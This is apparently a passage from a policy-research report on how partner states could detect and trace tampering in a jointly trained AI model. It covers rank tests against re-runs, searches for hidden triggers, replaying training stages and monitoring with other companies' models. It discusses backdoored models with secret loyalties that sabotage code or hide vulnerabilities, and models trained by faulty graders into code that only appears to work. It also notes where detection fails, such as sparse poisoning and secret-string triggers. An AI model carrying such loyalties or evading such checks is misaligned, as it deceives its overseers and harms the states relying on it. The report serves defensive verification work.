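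The usual corrections for multiple tests are of little use here, because 19 re-runs can't produce a p-value below 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 500 topics, that lowers a 5% level to 0.01%, which would take 9,999 re-runs to reach. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict, since it limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged topics. Even with that share set at 10%, it would flag nothing unless the official model ranked first on at least 250 of the 500 topics.

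Reporting b/n as the p-value would make the problem worse. In Phipson and Smyth's genetics example, a study tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero and remain significant after any correction.

A better approach is to rank the 20 models by their oddest topics. For each model and topic, the second party takes the gap between that model's rate and the average of the other 19, and divides it by the spread among those 19. Each model's score is the largest of its 500 results. A clean re-run will also look strange on some topic, so the official model fails the test only if its score is higher than every re-run's. This counts as one test, with a 5% false-alarm rate regardless of the number of topics.

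Confirming a suspicious topic with fresh replies does not replace this comparison. *Identically Trained Language Models* chose each model's most vulnerable prompts using half of its replies and scored them on the other half, which removes the effect of lucky samples. But if the official run's seed happened to make the model harsher on one topic, the model will be just as harsh in new replies and look just as unusual beside new re-runs.

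The choice of topics can create a similar bias. Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of prompts for every suspect model and treated models with unrelated backdoors as controls for each group. If a group scores highly for nearly every model, its prompts are probably the cause.

A project may also want to test several official models, such as successive updates, against one set of re-runs. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that the resulting p-values are dependent, because an unusually narrow reference set makes every test item look odd. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls false alarms on average, but Fisher's method, which combines many p-values into one overall test, does not. With three times as many test items as reference items and an intended false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate for Fisher's method approaches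 20.5% as both sets grow.

The averages can also mislead a party that has only one reference set. For a measure computed on each model separately, there is a 0.9¹⁹ chance, or about 14%, that more than 10% of clean models would exceed all 19 re-runs. A party that keeps using such a set will get too many false alarms.

### Triggers that the test prompts miss

None of this helps if the hidden behavior never appears during the test. Let q be the fraction of test prompts on which it would appear. The chance of missing it on N independently chosen prompts is (1 − q)ᴺ, or about e^(−qN) when q is small. For a 95% chance of at least one sighting, this has to fall to 5%, which gives

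N ≈ ln(20)/q ≈ 3/q.

A behavior that appears on one prompt in 1,000 requires about 3,000 prompts, and one that appears on one in a million requires 3 million. Seeing it at least five times, which would make a fluke or a labeling error a less likely explanation, takes about 9.2/q prompts, where q is the fraction of prompts on which the behavior appears.

q depends on the prompts as much as on the backdoor. A trigger that occurs only in one ministry's software may never occur in public chat logs but appear in every prompt that imitates that software. Systematic coverage is also more likely to find a backdoor than random sampling. Suppose a loyalty requires one combination of 40 politicians and 50 kinds of user, and appears in 70% of conversations with that combination. Testing each of the 2,000 combinations three times has a 97% chance of revealing it, compared with 88% for 6,000 prompts with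 randomly chosen combinations.

Neither approach works against a secret string. If an insider picks three tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possible strings. Someone testing a billion random guesses a day would need more than 8,000 years to have a 95% chance of finding the right one.

Methods that respond to prompts near the trigger can make the search easier, but not reliably. Haselhorst and colleagues measured the response to near misses in eight backdoored models. The z-scores for the cosine version ranged from about 0.5 to 33, and two were below 1, too low to notice among hundreds of topics.

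If testing finds the trigger, the rank test understates the evidence. The p-value is still 5% even if the official model sabotages code on hundreds of prompts and none of the 19 re-runs do, because ranks ignore the size of the gap. Investigators should treat flagrant behavior as evidence in its own right and use the rank test only for differences that clean runs could plausibly produce.

### The value of an alarm

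The probability that an alarm is correct depends on the test's false-alarm rate, how common tampering is, and how often the test detects it. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 5%, 5% of comparable projects have been tampered with, and the test detects 30% of those cases. Then about 24% of alarms would be correct, not 95%. The assumed detection rate is low because the tampering may be in shared inputs, or the prompts may miss its trigger.

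Suppose 50 of 1,000 projects are tampered with, and the test raises an alarm for 15 of them. It also raises false alarms for 5% of the 950 clean projects, or about 47.5. After an alarm, the probability of tampering is therefore 15/62.5, or 24%, up from 5%. Without an alarm, 35 tampered projects remain among 937.5, so the probability falls only to about 3.7%.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Probability of tampering after an alarm | After no alarm |
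|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 24% | 3.7% |
| 30% | 1% | 61% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 17% | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 5% | 49% | 0.6% |

The 17% in the third row is the false-alarm rate when a project released the best of four attempts and the second party did not account for this selection. An alarm is then weak evidence of tampering, although the calculated p-value would still be 5%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% makes an alarm much more convincing, but the rank test needs 99 re-runs to do this. The lower rate barely makes the absence of an alarm more reassuring, because that depends mainly on the detection rate. A state that wants reassurance should therefore spend any additional money on better test prompts or on replacing more of the shared inputs rather than on more re-runs.

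## Tracing a divergence to its source and choosing which model to use

Suppose the official model complies with 21% of the unsafe requests in a test and the second model with 12%, and that, according to the rank test, such a gap rarely arises by chance. The partners still can't tell from this result which training stage caused the gap, whether anyone intended it, or which model is safer to use. Finding the stage mostly requires more computing, but answering the other two questions also requires judgments about people.

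### Crossing the stages

If both parties saved a checkpoint after each stage, either can continue training from the other's. The second party can apply its own later stages to the official checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning, and someone can apply the official later stages to the second party's checkpoint from the same point. With the two original models, this gives four combinations. The table treats everything after supervised fine-tuning as one stage and shows two possible sets of results, with invented compliance rates.

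| Supervised fine-tuning | Later stages | If one stage is responsible | If the gap needs both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| official | official | 21% | 21% |
| official | second party's | 20% | 12% |
| second party's | official | 13% | 12% |
| second party's | second party's | 12% | 12% |

In the third column, replacing the official fine-tuning lowers the rate by 8 points regardless of which later stages follow, while replacing the official later stages lowers it by only 1 point. Investigators should therefore focus on the data and code for supervised fine-tuning.

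The models in the top two rows both show the 8-point drop, but these results are not independent because both models were trained from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. An unusual seed in that fine-tuning stage would affect both. To rule this out, the second party would have to repeat the fine-tuning several times and apply the same later stages to each result.

The last column is harder to interpret. An insider may have split the poison between the stages, as in the attacks Sanderson and colleagues studied, or all of the poison may be in the official fine-tuning data, with the second party's later stages erasing its effect and the official ones preserving it. Testing the official fine-tuned checkpoint can help. If it already complies too often, the second explanation is more likely. If it behaves normally, both remain possible, because some hidden behavior stays dormant until later training.

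Later stages differ in how much of the earlier training they erase. Liu and colleagues gave eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B different political leans through supervised fine-tuning, then trained each copy further on eleven mixtures of opinions. When the further training was also supervised fine-tuning, the new data largely decided the outcome, and all eleven copies became neutral at some mixture between 40 and 60%. Direct preference optimization on balanced data left the copies close to their original leans. In sequences that included reinforcement learning, some of the copies did not become neutral with any mixture.

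The closest published example of stage crossing is the attempt to reproduce OLMo 2 1B. In that attempt, repeating preference optimization from the Allen Institute's own fine-tuned model removed most of a 5.2-point gap.

With four stages there are 16 combinations, but investigators don't have to train them all. They can apply the second party's remaining stages to the official checkpoint saved after the first, second or third stage, and see after which stage the gap appears. That takes three extra models, or two if they start with the middle checkpoint and then move earlier or later. They can reach the wrong conclusion if the gap appears only when two or more official stages are combined. The method also takes a lot of compute when reinforcement learning comes last, because every mixed model has to go through it.

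Copying parts of the network between checkpoints requires no training. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) uses this method to study why models accept a wrong answer that the user suggests. This tendency grew between preference optimization and the end of reinforcement learning. The researchers swapped the attention components, which move information between tokens, in six middle layers of the two checkpoints. On new questions, this transferred 61 to 73% of the difference in the tendency in both model families tested.

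However, some randomly chosen sets of layers worked about as well when they included one particular layer. A successful exchange therefore doesn't prove that training changed the behavior in that part of the network. The checkpoints came from adjacent stages of the same training sequence, and exchanging parts between two separately post-trained models is riskier because their layers may no longer work together.

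### Searching a stage for the first mismatch

Once investigators have traced the divergence to one stage, they can replay that stage exactly from its recorded inputs. If the replay reproduces the official checkpoint, the cause is in the recorded data, rewards or code, which investigators then have to read. If it doesn't, something outside the record changed the run, and they need to find out when.

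*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to find where two training runs diverge. The method is optimistic because the client accepts the trained model unless an auditor challenges it. The trainer hashes the weights at regular intervals during training, then builds a tree by repeatedly combining the hashes in pairs until one hash represents the whole run. The auditor repeats the run and builds a tree the same way. If the final hashes differ, the two parties work back down the tree, following the branch with the earliest mismatch. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten comparisons find the first one that doesn't match. A judge with little computing power can then recompute just the segment between that checkpoint and the previous one to see who is right.

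Different chips round sums differently, so two honest runs would normally fail this comparison. Srivastava and colleagues calculate each layer's output with extra digits and then round it, which usually removes the discrepancy. Rounding can still produce different results when a value lies near the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. If one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

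This method produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip, both when training an image classifier with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step.

A dishonest trainer could falsify the rounding record but would gain little control by doing so. In a comparison of ordinary runs, the final weights differed by 1.1 units when the type of chip changed and by 133 units when the order of the data changed. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a trainer who can alter only the rounding could not plant a backdoor of its choice, but they call for more research on what such a trainer could achieve.

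The size of the rounding record is the main obstacle at larger scale. For GPT-2, the record took about 20 megabytes per step of 512 tokens, or 40 kilobytes per token. If it grows in proportion to the number of layers times their width, a model with 64 layers of width 5,120 would need about 36 times as much per token, or roughly 1.4 petabytes for a billion training tokens.

Later systems avoid this record. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) makes every chip add numbers in the same order, which made training a Llama model with about one billion weights some 60% slower on one type of chip. When two trainers disagree, each sends a referee the hashes of its saved checkpoints, then re-runs only the disputed segment with more frequent checkpoints. They repeat this until the dispute is narrowed to one step. With 20 checkpoints at each level, this repeats less than 6% of the training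 (1/20 + 1/400 + …). The search then continues inside that step until it reaches a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, which the referee can compute itself.

*TAO* (2025) allows small numerical differences instead of eliminating them, with a separate tolerance for each kind of operation. If a disputed result is too close for a theoretical bound to decide, a committee votes on it. States that distrust each other would probably accept a recomputation more readily than a vote.

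For reinforcement learning, the auditor could treat the model's saved attempts as data and replay only the updates, but it would also have to confirm that the official model wrote those attempts.

### Checking single updates during training

Searching for the source of a divergence after training means repeating at least one whole stage. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, propose checking individual updates during training instead. Their method, Proof-of-Training-Steps, takes less compute because the auditor recomputes only the last layers of the network.

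For each update, the trainer gives the auditor the weights before and after it, the batch of training examples and the settings. The auditor starts from the earlier weights, freezes all but the last layer or last few layers, and repeats the update. Freezing the other layers does not affect the result for one step, because the change to the last layers depends on the weights before the update. Over several steps the frozen layers become out of date, and the method became less accurate in tests of up to four steps at a time.

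The auditor then measures the distance between its last layers and the trainer's. It repeats the training several times and sets the threshold for suspicion at a high quantile of the distances among its own runs. This applies the idea of ordinary variance to single updates, which take little compute to repeat.

Seddik and colleagues tested the method on versions of Llama, Falcon and Qwen with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The dishonest trainer claimed to have used clean batches of 16 examples but had poisoned 10 to 75% of each batch. In three of the four models, checking only the final layer showed a marked change when 10% of the examples were poisoned. For Llama-3.2-1B the change appeared only at 50%, though checking a few more layers helped. Checking took up to 70% less computation than repeating the full update and was up to three times as fast as training. When the trainer hid three additional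 poisoned updates, the distance more than tripled.

The attacks were crude, which makes these results hard to apply to a careful insider. With 25% poison, the models refused 69 to 88% of harmless requests that contained the trigger, but also 15 to 46% of those without it, which ordinary users would soon notice. Even the lowest rate, 10%, puts one or two poisoned examples in a batch of 16, whereas a careful insider could put one in a batch of several hundred. Seddik and colleagues also assume both parties have identical hardware, and did not test reinforcement learning or large models.

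More importantly, like exact replay, the method cannot detect poison in a batch that the trainer declares truthfully.

The partners could use the method for random spot checks during the official run. If an insider alters 60 updates and the auditor checks 5% of all updates, the chance of checking at least one altered update is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. But they would have to arrange the checks before training starts, because few projects keep the weights from before and after every update.

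### Innocent causes to rule out

If one state accuses another of sabotage, the accusation is hard to withdraw, so investigators should test innocent explanations first. Faults in the evaluation are the easiest to find, and investigators should look for them before training any mixed models. *What Broke & Why* recommends starting with the number of test items, the settings for sampling replies, and the program that extracts answers from those replies.

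Both models should run on the same machines with the same software. *AgriManager* (2026), a study of models that manage simulated farms, notes that a different chip or driver can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens, even when the model always picks the most likely token. In a long task, every later action may then differ.

Evaluating one model twice shows how much of a gap between models' scores comes from the test. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) repeated the evaluation for one of three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs. On benchmarks with 50 to 127 tasks, scores varied by 2.7 to 5.3 points across the runs, and the researchers attributed most of that variation to evaluation noise.

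Software versions can also matter during training. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) compares a new training program with an established one on a small GPT-2 model. Two runs of the established program on different machines differed by 0.0035 in loss, the measure of prediction error, while the new program differed from the established one by 0.0608. A second party that writes its own code should measure how much the code changes the loss on a small model before attributing any gap to an insider.

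Some version changes are harmless. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) changed its version of a widely used library partway through the study. It rescored 210 stored items with the new version, and the largest difference was 0.00005 nats, far below any effect it reported. Converting a model's weights from one file format to another needs a similar check. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compared the raw token scores of converted models with those from the original code.

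Changes to graders can have larger effects. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the damage depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Suppose a grader accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of right ones. If its errors depend on nothing else, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to

1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

With ρ⁺ = 0.05 and ρ⁻ = 0.20, the difference 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ is 0.75, so the model's training signal is weaker but still correct. But if the grader always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, reinforcement learning can teach the model to produce it.

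*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives realistic examples of faulty graders, such as one that accepts the first number in a reply or one that mistakes printed text for a working program. A model trained with such a grader may write code that only appears to work, which could look like deliberate sabotage. Investigators can check for a grader fault by running the official grader and a stricter one on the same saved replies, then reading the replies that the two graded differently.

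Undocumented data fixes may be the hardest innocent cause to confirm. An engineer might find 3,000 broken examples on the second day of fine-tuning and delete them without updating the log. A replay that follows the log would stop matching the official run from that point on. If the engineer's account is true, a replay that deletes the same examples at the same step should match the official checkpoint. But a match wouldn't prove that the change was harmless, because an insider could describe poisoning as a repair. Someone still has to read every example that was added or removed.

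An innocent cause should also explain the size of the gap. If correcting a grader reduces a 9-point gap to 7 points, most of the gap is still unexplained.

### Replacing the official model

Using the second model instead of the official one removes any tampering confined to inputs the two runs did not share, but not tampering inherited from shared inputs, such as a backdoor in the base weights.

Switching to the second model means trusting the party that trained it, whose staff chose the data, wrote the graders and handled the weights, perhaps with nobody from the other states present. They had as much opportunity to install a secret loyalty as the project's insiders did. A difference between the models does not show which one was tampered with, and a state might tamper with its own run to trigger an alarm and get its model into service. The partners should therefore agree beforehand that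 an alarm will never automatically put the second model into use.

Before anyone relies on the second model, its run should pass the checks required of the official run, including logging all inputs in advance and letting the other partners replay segments of their choice. The model also needs a full safety evaluation, since the second party may have spent far less effort on its recipe than the project did.

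A re-run by each side provides more information. Suppose states A and B each post-train the base separately, giving three models including the official one. If only the official model sabotages code, suspicion falls on the official run, and if only A's model does, it falls on A. If both the official model and A's sabotage code, they may share a poisoned input that B replaced. This comparison works like a vote, so it can give the wrong answer if most of the runs are compromised.

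Exact replay needs only one honest party. In Arun and colleagues' system, the referee can prove which trainer computed a step wrongly, so it will accept one honest trainer's result over those of any number of dishonest ones. If all the trainers are dishonest, it will accept a wrong result. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a client could have two competing providers audit each other, and two rival states could do the same. Each would keep a complete record of its own run and replay the other's, though people would still have to inspect the recorded data.

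If the investigation finds the source, it is usually best to use neither existing model. The partners can return to the last checkpoint that both sides accept, correct the faulty input, and repeat every later step from that checkpoint. Training the tampered model further would take less compute but be less safe, because the effects of tampering may persist. Balanced preference data, for example, left most of the lean in place in Liu and colleagues' leaning models.

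If the investigation doesn't find the source, the partners have to weigh the harm a possibly tampered model could do against the harm from waiting. They could restrict both models to work that people can easily check. Each state could also use the model it trusts more for its own ministries, although both models would still have the same base. Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring AI systems in use, because testing may never establish that a model is free of tampering.

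### Using models from other companies as a check

Monitoring works better if the monitor doesn't share the hidden loyalty of the model it monitors. Models from different companies probably don't share one, because a secret loyalty exists only where someone has installed it, and one actor is unlikely to have succeeded at every company. If three companies' models review the same code and one of them hides vulnerabilities for a foreign state, the other two should not hide them. This reasoning doesn't apply to harmful goals that arise by accident, since similar training methods could produce them at every company.

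*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Other companies' assistants would have little reason to consult the same person, so comparing their answers with the model's would make the behavior conspicuous.

The argument is much weaker for the official and second models, because they share a base. Suppose there is a 3% chance that an insider has put a lasting backdoor in the base weights, and a 2% chance of tampering in each post-training run. Each model then has about a 4.9% chance of being compromised. If the two models were independent, the chance that both were compromised would be about 0.24%. Because they share a base, it is about 3%, more than 12 times as high. Using one of these models to monitor the other therefore gives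 little protection against a backdoor they both inherited.

Models from different companies are not completely independent either. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher who in 2025 placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. The text let users bypass the model's safeguards. Another company that collected the same repositories could have taken in the same text. Companies also train on each other's outputs. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, political leans passed from Llama teacher models to student models from other families, even though the training data contained no explicit questions about opinions. A state with good intelligence services might also have insiders at several companies.

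Even so, an outside model with a separate base is a better monitor than either of the project's own models. But if the joint project is well ahead of every company, the outside model may not be capable enough to recognize a subtle vulnerability in the official model's code. The project could partly make up for this by having the official model write shorter programs and justify each step, so that a weaker model or a person can check the work.
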